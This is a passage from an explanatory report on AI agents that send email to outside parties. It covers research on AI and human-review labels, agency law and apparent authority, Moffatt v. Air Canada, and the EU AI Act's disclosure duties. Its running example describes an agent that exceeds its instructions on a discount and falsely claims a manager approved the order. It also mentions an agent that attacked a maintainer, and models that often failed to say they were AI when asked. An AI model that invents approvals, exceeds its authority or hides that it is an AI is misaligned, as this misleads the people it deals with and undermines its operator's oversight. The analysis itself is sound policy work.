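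The results on perceived accuracy are harder to reconcile. Gallegos and colleagues found that the label did not change how accurate the messages seemed, but it lowered perceived accuracy in the Darden experiments and in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), where it had little effect on other responses. Differences in wording and subject may explain some of this conflict. In *More Than Saying “It's AI”*, Le, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that consumers' opinions of an advertisement depended partly on how clearly it seemed to explain what the AI had done.

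Readers may prefer a more detailed AI disclosure even if it doesn't make them trust the content more. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles that had no disclosure, a single line about AI, or a longer explanation that also confirmed human editorial oversight. Around two thirds of the 40 participants preferred the longer explanation. But the study found a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in the news, although not every disclosure reduced trust. The study had too few participants to settle which wording works best.

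Small effects could be bad for recipients, because if an AI label doesn't change what they do, it can't get them to take the precautions that an unsupervised agent calls for. The potter might read that an AI had written the order, think a little less of the café chain, and buy the clay anyway.

### What happens to everything without a label

Labels also affect how people judge unlabelled messages. When some news stories carry a warning from fact-checkers, readers find the stories without warnings more credible, even if nobody has checked them. This is called the implied truth effect, and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* notes that it persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

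A quality label has the opposite effect. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) tested a certificate for trustworthy AI in three experiments. In the largest, 846 people, nearly all living in the UK, each rated two fictional AI systems. Some participants saw one system with the certificate, which the researchers said came from a panel of experts, and one without it, while the others saw two uncertified systems. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how competent and reliable each system seemed (cognitive trust) and whether they would use it.

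| Average rating | People who saw a certificate | People who saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust in the system that could carry the certificate | 5.06 | 4.27 |
| Cognitive trust in the other, uncertified system | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Intention to use the system that could carry the certificate | 4.04 | 3.40 |
| Intention to use the other, uncertified system | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The certificate raised trust in the system that had it, but the system without it lost about 0.3 points in both cognitive trust and people's willingness to use it. Affective trust, which covers whether the system seems to care about its users, did not clearly change. The certificate had about the same effect for a system that screens job applicants as for one that recommends music. The stakes might have mattered more if people were weighing how much depended on the certificate being right.

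The loss of trust in the uncertified system would be appropriate if that system were less reliable, but the systems were fictional, so there was no correct amount of trust. The same loss would be unfair to a careful small business that couldn't afford the certificate. The researchers also stated explicitly that the uncertified system "has not received a certification label". Companies rarely announce what they lack on their websites or in their emails, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

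Together, these results suggest that an AI label and a human-review label would have opposite effects on trust in unlabelled email. If recipients treat "written by AI" as a warning, they may trust unlabelled messages more. If many operators added "checked by a person", recipients might begin to doubt messages without that line, including those written entirely by people.

Reactions to an AI label also depend on what else people think they are seeing. The same EEG paper describes work by Jakesch and colleagues in which participants read Airbnb profiles that humans had written. Saying that an AI had written them reduced trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. People may therefore be more suspicious of an email labelled as AI-written when it arrives among messages from colleagues than when they expect every message to come from an AI.

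### Is a missing AI label proof that a person checked?

These experiments show that many people take a missing AI label to mean that a human wrote the text, but none asked whether people take it to mean that a human reviewed the text. Of the participants whom Gallegos and colleagues told nothing about the author, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. These were policy messages in a survey, and people may be more suspicious of those than of ordinary mail. Zhu and Molnar's email readers and the patients at Duke seemed to assume a human author by default.

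People seem more likely to assume a human is involved when the work is good. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit unlabelled artworks they like to humans, whatever the actual source. The study doesn't establish whether people like a picture because they think a person made it, or think so because they like it. If the same holds for email, well-written messages from unsupervised agents would be the most likely to pass for human work, and the mistake would become more common as models improve.

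A missing AI label is a better sign of a human author when more of the emails from agents are labelled. Suppose a supplier gets 1,000 emails, 400 from people and 600 from agents. If half of the agents' emails have an AI label, 700 emails are unlabelled, and people wrote 57% of them. If 90% of the agents' emails have one, only 460 are unlabelled, and people wrote 87% of them.

The 60 emails that agents still send without labels have also become more convincing, because the supplier has learned that unlabelled emails nearly always come from people. So wider use of labels would protect recipients from most agents but make them more vulnerable to the rest.

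Even if every email from an agent were labeled, the supplier couldn't tell which ones a person had checked. If people assume, as Altay and Gilardi's readers did, that nobody checked them, a company gets little credit for careful review and has less reason to pay for it.

### Testing trust in what agents do

Few experiments study people affected by a real agent's actions. Most ask participants to rate an imaginary sender or a fictional product. Yang and colleagues' study is more realistic because real customers made decisions with money at stake, but those customers knew they were getting advice and could ignore it. A supplier who receives an order has to decide whether to fill it, and a maintainer who receives code has to decide whether to spend time on it. They can also reply, phone someone or wait, and rating scales don't capture those responses.

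A better experiment would count the errors that nobody catches. Researchers could send realistic orders to suppliers who had agreed to take part, put mistakes in some of them, and vary both the review and the label. Suppose that without a label, 60% of suppliers phone to confirm an order, and that only 30% do so when they read "reviewed by our purchasing team". With the error rates from the start of this section, and assuming that every phone call reveals a mistake, 1,000 orders would give these results:

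| Actual review | Label | Wrong orders sent | Phone calls | Wrong orders that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 600 | 40 |
| Careful | None | 20 | 600 | 8 |
| Careful | "Reviewed" | 20 | 300 | 14 |
| Nominal | "Reviewed" | 100 | 300 | 70 |

In this example, labelling carefully reviewed orders as reviewed saves suppliers 300 phone calls but leaves six more mistakes uncaught, which may be worthwhile for cheap orders. Putting the same label on nominally reviewed orders saves just as many calls but leaves 70 mistakes uncaught, compared with 40 if the operator had neither reviewed the orders nor claimed to. More than about 54% of labelled orders would need careful review for them to produce fewer uncaught mistakes than unreviewed orders without a label.

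The real figures could be quite different. The effect on phone calls matters most, and researchers know least about it. A survey that found higher trust in the labelled orders would not show whether reviewers had read them.

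## Who bears the loss when the assumed oversight was missing?

When a mistake gets past both the operator and the third party, one of them has to pay for it. Suppose the café chain's agent gets the number of mugs right this time but the price wrong. The potter normally charges 10 euros a mug. Reyes has told the agent to order 400 only if the potter takes at least 20% off, which would bring the bill to 3,200 euros. The agent settles for 10% off, so the bill comes to 3,600 euros. It writes from the chain's purchasing address, under Reyes's name, and says that a manager has approved the discount, though no manager has seen it. The potter believes the email and makes the mugs, and Reyes then refuses to pay more than 3,200 euros.

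### Apparent authority

If a human assistant had done this, the answer would be fairly clear under agency law. The operator would be the principal, and there are rules for when a principal must honour an agreement its agent made with a third party. The rules described here are American, and other countries' rules differ in detail.

A human agent has actual authority to do what the principal asked and whatever else the agent reasonably understands the task to require. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a boss who asks an assistant to get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning but doesn't name a courier. The assistant may reasonably pick the most expensive one, at $150. If the boss had set a $100 limit, the assistant might have to pay the extra $50.

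A third party usually can't see such instructions, so the law also recognises apparent authority. A principal must honour a deal that the agent had no permission to make if the principal's own conduct led the third party to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. Riedl and Desai explain that the principal is responsible for managing signs of authority, such as job titles, and so bears the risk when those signs mislead. Otherwise, a principal could keep the profitable deals and disown the rest, and people would stop dealing with agents.

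The third party's belief has to come from something the principal did. An agent can't give itself authority by claiming to have it, so the sentence about the manager's approval barely helps the potter on its own. But the chain gave the agent its purchasing address and let it sign as Reyes. A 10% discount is unremarkable, and the potter had no way of learning about the 20% instruction. If a court treated the AI agent like a human assistant, the chain would probably owe her the full 3,600 euros.

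Her position would change less than one might expect if she had known that nobody was supervising the agent.

| What the potter knew | Does the deal bind the chain? |
|---|---|
| She believed that a manager had approved an ordinary price | Probably |
| She knew that nobody checked the agent's emails, but also that the chain let it place orders | Probably, if the terms were ordinary |
| She knew that nobody had checked the email, and the agent offered 90 euros a mug | Probably not, because a reasonable seller would have asked |
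| She knew that large orders needed a manager's approval and that nobody had given it | No, unless the chain later accepted the deal |

An operator may allow an agent to buy things without asking anyone, so an unsupervised agent can still have full authority. The potter's belief that a manager was supervising the agent matters mainly when the terms are unusual, because a manager's approval would make them easier to believe. If Reyes had clicked "approve" without reading, the chain would still owe the money, and a signed payment mandate would make his approval easy to prove.

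### Where the comparison with human agents breaks down

In law, a person becomes an agent by agreeing to act for someone else, which software can't do. Desai and Riedl therefore treat agency law as a list of problems to prevent, many of them through software design, and don't recommend applying it directly to AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) also uses agency law as a guide, without arguing that it already governs software.

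Whether an agent is human or software matters to third parties because they can sue a human. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate a third party for the loss, under a rule called the warranty of authority. Human agents who hide whom they work for can also become personally responsible for the contract. These rules give human agents a reason to be honest that software lacks, because it has no money to lose. Riedl and Desai give the example of bots that book restaurant tables for resale. If nobody turns up, the restaurant may have no one to pursue except the bot's developer, and it may not know who that is.

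Kolt adds that penalties and rewards mainly address disloyalty, but AI agents often cause harm because they aren't competent at the task. The chain's agent gained nothing by accepting the smaller discount.

A court could avoid some of these difficulties by treating the agent as a tool. The UK law firm Cripps takes the view that an AI system has no legal identity, so it is an instrument through which its user acts, and the user must accept the terms it agrees to. That would simplify the potter's claim, since a tool has no authority to exceed. The Ninth Circuit also treated Perplexity's shopping agent as its user's tool, but only under hacking law.

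In several disputes over prices, the business itself decided whether to honour what its software had offered. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal article that favours applying apparent authority to chatbots, describes a customer-service bot that gave a customer an unapproved discount. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026) covers a customer who thought he had out-bargained a salesman, but an AI had made the offer to buy back his car. The dealer withdrew the offer as too generous, although Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, considered it reasonable. But Desai and Riedl mention the head of an online business who honoured prices that his software had quoted by mistake.

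Cancelling a deal does little harm if the customer gets the deposit back and hasn't spent anything else, but the potter has already made 400 mugs and could lose the money spent on them.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling against a company over its chatbot's statements relied on negligence, not apparent authority. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

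Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto, applied for the reduction within a week, and later sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline couldn't agree on a refund.

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove five things:

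1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
5. That reliance caused a loss.

Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

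Both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee. So a company can be liable for an AI's statement even if the customer doesn't think a human wrote it. The case didn't test whether a false belief in supervision would strengthen a claim.

The decision is also a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in an email to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem superficially. Air Canada weakened its defence by relying on contract terms that it never gave the tribunal. A lawyer quoted by Out-Law News said the judgment affects only this case but points to a wider risk for businesses. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* still used the decision in July 2026 as its main example of courts holding companies liable for false chatbot answers.

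A court in Hangzhou, China, reached a different result. City News Service reports that a chatbot gave a user named Liang false information, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost at first instance. The court reasoned that the chatbot's promise was not a binding offer because an AI has no capacity for civil rights and so can't express a legally recognised intention.

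The different facts make the two rulings easier to reconcile. Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares, while Liang tried to enforce a promise that few people would think the developer had authorised. But the Hangzhou court's reasoning could apply well beyond Liang's case. If an AI can never express an intention on anyone's behalf, the café chain could argue that its agent never accepted the potter's price. She would then have to rely on claiming that the email misled her. Neither case involved a business that had deliberately put an agent in charge of ordering.

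### False claims that someone checked

The potter may have a claim for misrepresentation as well as one under the contract, since she believed the false statement about the manager and made the mugs because of it. The main dispute might be whether the chain took reasonable care to stop its agent from inventing approvals. If she had known that no manager had seen the price, she couldn't have relied on the statement, and the misrepresentation claim would fail even if the contract still bound the chain.

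The two claims could also be worth different amounts. Under the contract, she would get the agreed 3,600 euros. Damages for misrepresentation should put her where she would have been without the false statement. If she spent 1,500 euros on clay, glaze and firing and can't sell the mugs to anyone else, she might get only the 1,500 euros. In *Moffatt*, the distinction mattered little in practice, because Rivers awarded the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare, which was roughly the refund that the chatbot had promised.

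An operator that knowingly advertises reviews it doesn't carry out may be committing fraud. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports on a related decision by Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, the top judge of Delaware's business court. Companies sometimes defend exaggerated claims as puffery, meaning vague sales talk that nobody should take literally. McCormick's ruling indicates that this defence won't always protect a company that falsely claims its AI product works, at least when it uses the claim to attract investment.

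That case was about what an AI could do, not whether people checked it. But "a manager approves every order" is also a specific factual claim that a court could test against the company's records. A vague phrase like "human in the loop" would be much harder to prove false.

### The watchman at the crossing

An operator can also lead people to rely on supervision without mentioning it. Suppose that for two years Reyes read every order the agent sent and corrected any mistake within the hour. The potter learned that an order was safe to fill if no correction came. If Reyes stops reading the orders, the potter will get no correction even when an order is wrong.

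The Sixth Circuit considered a similar problem in *Erie R. Co. v. Stewart* (1930). A train hit a truck at a railway crossing in Cleveland and injured Stewart, a passenger in the truck. The railway kept a watchman at the crossing, although no law required it to. When the train came, he was inside or just outside his hut, and he gave no warning until it was too late. Stewart knew about the watchman and took his absence from the crossing as a sign that it was safe to cross.

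The court upheld the judgment in Stewart's favour. The railway had been under no statutory duty to employ a watchman, but it had led people to rely on one. It therefore had to take reasonable care that their reliance was not "converted into a trap". It could end the practice only if it took reasonable care to warn people. Because it gave no explanation for the watchman's failure, the trial judge could tell the jury that the railway had been negligent.

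The judges disagreed about travellers who hadn't known of the watchman. The majority thought his absence alone probably wouldn't amount to negligence towards them, since they had never relied on him. Judge Tuttle thought the railway owed every traveller the same duty, because it had to expect that any of them might have learned of the practice, even just a moment earlier.

By analogy, an operator that has led its suppliers to rely on human review should tell them before ending that review. A one-line email might be enough. The majority's reasoning would protect the potter after two years of corrected orders, but probably not a supplier who received a first order last week. Judge Tuttle's might protect both if the practice were widely known, for example from the chain's website.

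The case is only an analogy, though, and doesn't establish a rule for AI agents. Stewart suffered a physical injury, while the potter would lose money, and courts are generally more reluctant to impose a duty of care for purely financial losses. Applying its rule to AI agents could also discourage operators from starting voluntary reviews, although they could end them without liability by giving notice.

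### Finding someone to complain to

A legal claim helps only people who can show what happened and afford to pursue it. Moffatt had a screenshot, knew which company to blame and could use an inexpensive tribunal. It still took about 15 months from the first refund request to the order for $812.02. Many people with smaller losses would give up.

People outside an agent's work often have less information about it. The table gives fuller results from Shi and DiFranzo's review of 63 public documents about agents. One document is missing from the rows for checks and repairs because the category didn't apply to it.

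| What the document described | Clearly | Partly | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring or records of the agent's actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Handing a problem to someone else | 7 | 43 | 10 | 3 |
| A check before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

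Nearly half of the documents clearly recognised that agents affect outsiders, but only one clearly described how someone could contest an action. The standard was fairly strict, since a feedback form counted as a clear route only if the document also explained how someone would review the complaint. Records of an agent's actions didn't have to be available to the people affected. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a log can help developers find a fault without giving outsiders a way to get it corrected.

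The counts cover only publicly visible information, so they don't measure how common complaint procedures are. The sample also isn't representative, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail. Most were research papers, which have little reason to describe customer service. But the pattern was similar in the 17 documents that weren't research papers. Nine of them clearly described records, and one clearly described a way to contest an action.

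An unpublished procedure may be almost useless to an outsider. If the potter can't find a person at the chain, she has to decide whether a dispute over 400 euros is worth a lawsuit.

### Should third parties carry some of the risk?

Desai and Riedl are less worried than many legal scholars about agents that make unwanted purchases. They argue that trade between strangers has always been risky, and that banks, insurers and card companies have developed ways to manage that risk. An agent also can't buy anything online unless the seller's system accepts the order. Sellers can demand proof that the buyer can pay and reject orders that break their rules, so they can prevent some mistakes.

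Chargebacks on card payments already shift some of the loss to sellers, and Riedl and Desai note that customers can often use them when they believe an agent exceeded its authority. This protects the operator, so a potter who took payment by card could lose the money first and have to sue to get it back, even if apparent authority put agency law on her side.

The legal standard may also shift as AI agents become common. Apparent authority protects only reasonable beliefs, and it may become less reasonable to assume that a manager has read every order. Sellers would then have more reason to confirm large orders. The judges in *Stewart* likewise treated the watchman's absence as only a "qualified assurance of safety", so travellers still had to take some care.

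However, the operator is usually better placed to prevent the loss, because it writes the agent's instructions and decides whether anyone checks the emails. Kolt suggests dividing liability among developers and users according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. If a court applied these two factors to the café chain and the potter, both would probably favour the potter.

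Moving more of the loss to third parties would also weaken operators' reasons to supervise. Kolt quotes a warning that tort law already has this problem, because a principal's liability can depend on how much control they had over the agent. If courts applied that rule to AI, operators could reduce their liability by failing to control their agents. American agency law partly remedies this by also making principals liable for harm caused by negligent supervision. That liability matters most to bystanders such as Scott Shambaugh, who had no deal with the operator of the agent that attacked him and so couldn't rely on apparent authority.

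Desai and Riedl's argument works best for large online shops with automated checks. They concede that an agent can make promises and negotiate before any such checks are involved, which is how the potter's dispute began. She could phone to confirm every order, but someone at the chain would have to take the call, and it would usually be quicker for that person to read the order before the agent sent it.

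It would make more sense to expect third parties to catch only mistakes they can easily notice. The potter may know better than anyone at the chain how many mugs a café normally buys. She should probably phone about an order for 4,000, but she has little reason to phone about a 10% discount.

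## What must agents disclose by law?

The potter could have avoided the dispute over her 400 mugs if she had known that an AI agent wrote the email and that no manager had seen the price. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required developers to design agents so that people like her learn they are dealing with an AI, but it doesn't require anyone to tell them that no manager has seen the price.

### The duty to disclose an AI

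Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Article 50* reproduces the current text. A provider is roughly the system's developer. The café chain only uses the agent, so it is a "deployer", and Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers. If the chain had built the agent itself, it would be both a provider and a deployer.

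The Act has no special category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the general definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover them. The Commission gives the details in guidelines published on 20 July 2026 as the *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. In July the Commission approved only their content, and they were to apply once it had formally adopted them in every official language, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The other language versions are now available, and the Commission's website describes the guidelines as adopted.

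Under paragraph 31, agents must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act, both to the people who instruct them and to anyone they meet while carrying out a task, such as making a booking, handling correspondence or negotiating a contract. Developers often can't predict whom an agent will meet. When they can't, they must design and instruct the agent to disclose itself whenever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. This includes people who represent a company, so the potter is protected despite being in business.

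The duty to name the person behind the agent has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose the AI, because Article 50(1) mentions only the AI. Chan (2025), in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, a policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, had concluded that Article 50 doesn't require anyone to show whose AI it is. The Commission justifies adding this duty by the need for transparency about who delegated authority and who is accountable. Its reason is sensible, but a developer could argue in court that the Commission went beyond the law. The guidelines also leave open whether a company's name is enough. Still, the duty covers information that Scott Shambaugh lacked when the agent MJ Rathbun attacked him, since the agent's website disclosed that it was an AI but not who ran it.

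Under the guidelines, an agent can adequately disclose that it is an AI by, for example, putting an AI label at the top of an email. A notice in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark or a vague word such as "assistant" isn't enough by itself. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but riskier subjects such as health advice or complaints are likely to need reminders. An agent must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused about it. AI models in a cold-outreach role did so in less than 30% of cases when AISI asked them directly, so developers can't rely on a model's default behaviour to meet the standard.

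The exception for obvious cases applies only where an average member of the audience would have "almost no doubt left". The guidelines give the example of a coding assistant available only to professional developers. An ordinary business email would hardly ever qualify.

Developers remain responsible after they sell the product, whoever uses it. That is hard to reconcile with settings that let a business switch off every AI notice, as Intercom's do, even if the contract makes the business responsible for disclosure. The guidelines don't cover such settings, so the authorities will have to decide whether they are allowed.

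### When human review removes the duty

Article 50(1) covers an AI system only if it interacts directly with people, a condition explained in paragraph 30 of the guidelines. If a customer service employee uses an AI tool to help write replies, the customer is interacting with the employee, so nobody has to disclose the AI. The guidelines bar businesses from using the "mere possibility" of human review to get around the duty to disclose, so it isn't enough that an employee could have read a message. In services that mix human and AI messages, an AI-generated message needs disclosure unless humans have "properly reviewed and sent" it as the recipient's main contacts.

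The order for 400 mugs shows where this draws the line.

| What happens at the café chain | Does the email need an AI label? |
|---|---|
| Reyes reads the draft closely, sends it and handles the correspondence himself | No |
| Reyes approves the draft without reading it | Yes, because nobody has properly reviewed it |
| Reyes reads the draft closely, but the agent sends it and deals with the potter from then on | Probably, because the agent is her main contact |
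| Reyes could interrupt the agent or answer a question, but doesn't read the email | Yes, because a chance to review is not a review |
| Reyes reads the email in the log on Friday | Yes, because the review comes too late |
| Nobody looks at it | Yes |

An email with an AI label could therefore have had almost any form of supervision, including careful approval. A missing label should be more informative. If every developer and operator complied, an unlabelled email would come from a person who had either written it or properly reviewed it, much like a message without a disclaimer under California's AB 3030. But the potter can't distinguish the first row from the second, because she would get an unlabelled email in both if the software treated Reyes's click as a review. Conduit's software does something similar when it counts an employee who approves a draft as the sender.

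### What counts as real review

Paragraph 30 doesn't define "properly reviewed". The best available guide is the definition of human review for a separate duty in Article 50(4), which requires deployers to label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as a newspaper's AI summary of a town council's decision or a weather institute's storm warning. The deployer doesn't have to label the text if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and either a human has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it.

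The standard requires someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to deliberately examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Editorial control means that an editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power. A spelling check, an automated review, a written editorial policy or a quick approval doesn't count. The exception no longer applies if an AI makes substantive changes after the human has signed off. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* also stresses this point in its advice to businesses.

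According to the guidelines, a public safety warning can qualify if an official approves it before it goes out, but an article edited by another AI can't if a human has checked only its grammar. Whoever holds editorial responsibility is ultimately legally responsible for the publication and should make their identity and contact details easy to find. Readers of an unlabelled article therefore have someone to complain to, unlike many of the people affected by agents in earlier cases.

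Private correspondence is not published text, even when it is professional, so Article 50(4) doesn't cover the potter's email or a doctor's reply to a patient. The guidelines also define human review only for that exception. An authority might use the same definition to interpret "properly reviewed" in paragraph 30, but it isn't required to. Under that definition, many approvals that satisfy a company's internal procedure would fail.

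### What nobody has to disclose

None of the guidelines' 155 paragraphs requires an agent to tell an outsider whether a human is checking its work. The potter must be told that she is dealing with an AI, and the Commission thinks she must also be told that it acts for the café chain. Under Article 50, human supervision matters mainly because it can remove a duty to disclose something else.

One sentence in paragraph 31 of the guidelines seems to come close to requiring agents to disclose supervision. Under it, agents should identify themselves at key steps such as authorisation, reporting and validation, but only to the people who instruct them. That might help Reyes notice that he is relying on an agent's work, but it wouldn't tell the potter whether Reyes had approved anything. Law firms' summaries can obscure this limit. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists the disclosures at key steps without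 saying who receives them, while Stephenson Harwood describes them as repeating whom the agent acts for. Neither firm lists a duty to disclose supervision, which supports reading the guidelines as having none.

Other EU laws fill a small part of the gap. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies agents that screen job applicants as high-risk, and from December 2027 the AI Act's rules will require human oversight of high-risk systems. The organisation must also tell applicants that it is using such a system. An applicant could then infer that someone is supposed to be overseeing the agent, but she couldn't tell whether anyone had looked at her application.

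The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, goes further by requiring organisations to tell people about decisions that software makes about them without meaningful human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. This duty to disclose missing supervision could apply to an automatic rejection for a job, but would rarely apply to an order for mugs.

According to the guidelines, AI disclosure should help people "calibrate their trust", and it can do so in part. If the potter knows she is dealing with the chain's agent, she has a reason to confirm a large order and knows whom to call. But she can't tell from the label whether anyone has reviewed the order.

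There is also a reasonable case for not requiring disclosure of supervision. Supervision can change from one message to the next, and the agent may not know whether anyone read its draft. If the law required a statement about supervision that nobody could verify, careless operators would add "reviewed by a human" to every message, including those nobody had reviewed. A narrower duty to disclose when no human has approved a message would be harder to abuse, since operators have little reason to claim less supervision than they provide.

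### Purchases, code and hidden marks

Article 50(2) also requires developers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. Chan argued that this should extend to agents' actions, such as web requests and clicks. The Act's definition of an AI system lists "decisions" among its outputs, and most agents' actions take the form of text. Marking a web request could be as simple as adding the line "AI_generated: True", with a digital signature to show which developer added it.

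The Commission decided in paragraph 63 that a web request or browser action that people aren't meant to perceive directly is not synthetic content and needs no mark. Article 50(2) therefore doesn't require an agent to identify itself when it buys concert tickets through an automated checkout, and Amazon could not have used that rule to make Comet identify itself. If the agent contacts the shop's staff with a question, Article 50(1) applies.

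Similarly, developers don't have to mark AI-generated source code, including its comments, but a coding agent that discusses its pull request with a maintainer must disclose that it is an AI. The maintainer would probably value this disclosure more than a label on the code, since it comes when they have to decide whether to spend time on a conversation.

Watermarks in text won't help most people who receive email. Orrick explains that under the voluntary code of practice for Article 50(2), free-form text of more than 200 tokens should carry an invisible watermark. An email ordering mugs may well be shorter than that and need no watermark. The detection tools for free-form text may also be available only to experts such as researchers and fact-checkers. Even a perfect detector would show only that an AI wrote the text, not whether Reyes had read it.

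Chan acknowledges that as AI-generated content becomes common, knowing that something came from an AI will be less helpful in deciding whether to trust it. He suggests showing which AI system produced it, or whose system it was, and says he would trust a video call with an agent more if a known contact controlled it. This information is useful, but a known contact can also leave an agent unattended.

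### Research and personal use

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Researchers can therefore test whether people recognise an AI's voice without telling them the answer first. A separate exclusion for testing before a product's release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. AI Village is a harder case because, although it is an experiment, its agents run on commercial models and have written to people who never agreed to take part.

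The exclusion for personal use frees private individuals from the duties of deployers, so someone can post an AI-written article about local politics without a label, as long as it isn't part of their work. But it doesn't exempt developers from their duty under Article 50(1). If a private person's AI assistant emails a plumber, its developer must still have designed it to disclose that it is an AI.

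Open-source agents have to comply too, although the Act exempts software components that don't amount to an AI system. It isn't clear whether the provider of an agent like MJ Rathbun would be the project that publishes OpenClaw or the hobbyist who assembled and named the agent.

### State laws in the United States

American states have narrower rules. The table shows four of them as enacted by the end of 2025, and legislatures may have amended them since.

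| Law | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law, in force since 2019 | Someone uses a bot online and hides that it is artificial, in order to deceive people into a purchase or sale or to influence a vote | Clear disclosure of the bot, which avoids liability |
| California's AB 489, in force since January 2026 | An AI product offers health care or advice | No wording that implies a licensed human professional is providing it |
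| Utah's AI disclosure law, from 2024 and amended in 2025 | A business uses generative AI to deal with consumers | Disclosure when a consumer clearly asks, and from the start in high-risk dealings with licensed professions |
| Maine's chatbot law, from 2025 | A business's AI could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human | Clear notice that the consumer isn't dealing with a human |

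Utah's and Maine's laws protect consumers, so they wouldn't help a potter who sells to a café chain. California's bot law can cover sales between businesses, but only if someone intended to deceive. The chain could deny that intent by saying it had never changed the agent's signature. The EU's rule doesn't require intent to deceive, and it protects people who act for a business.

Human involvement also affects whether some of these laws apply. California defines a bot as an online account where all or nearly all of the actions are not the result of a person. An assistant that occasionally sends an email from its user's own account probably falls outside that definition, because the user still writes most of the messages. Utah's definition of generative AI covers systems that work with little or no human oversight. As in the EU, an operator's supervision can remove the duty to disclose the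 AI, but the operator doesn't have to tell anyone about the supervision.

AB 489 comes closest to banning a false cue. A chatbot that called itself "Dr. Lee" could break the law by suggesting that a doctor was giving the advice. It is less clear whether the law would cover a false claim that "our doctors oversee this service." That claim implies that the service itself isn't a doctor, but a patient might rely on it just as much. Laws against misleading advertising might apply instead.

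### Enforcement so far

National authorities enforce most of Article 50. The EU's AI Office has a smaller role, mainly where one company provides both the model and the system built on it, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Denmark was late in appointing its national supervisor and had not yet done so on 6 August, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). No case against an agent's developer has become prominent since then, though authorities may be investigating complaints privately.

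Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000, while a company with a turnover of €100 billion would risk up to €3 billion. Authorities have to consider the circumstances, so actual fines could be far smaller.

Developers of agents also have less official help than companies that only generate content. The code of practice covers Article 50(2) and (4), but not Article 50(1), so developers can't sign the code to show that their agents disclose themselves properly. They have to work out their own methods from the guidelines.

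Anyone may complain to an authority, including people the agent never contacted. In practice, a recipient has to suspect that an AI was involved before complaining, and the most serious violations give the least reason for suspicion. If the potter complained about the unlabelled email, the chain could answer that Reyes had reviewed it. The authority would then have to rely on the sender's records to check, as under AB 3030.

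## How can an agent signal its supervision, and who can check it?

The potter would not need an authority to inspect the café chain's records if the email itself carried good evidence that Reyes had reviewed it. Several groups have proposed ways for agents to identify themselves, and a few of these also cover human approval.

### What a useful signal would contain

Someone who hears from an agent would want to know five things. Four of them already appear in a rule or a proposal.

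1. *The sender is an AI.* EU law requires developers to design agents so that people learn this.
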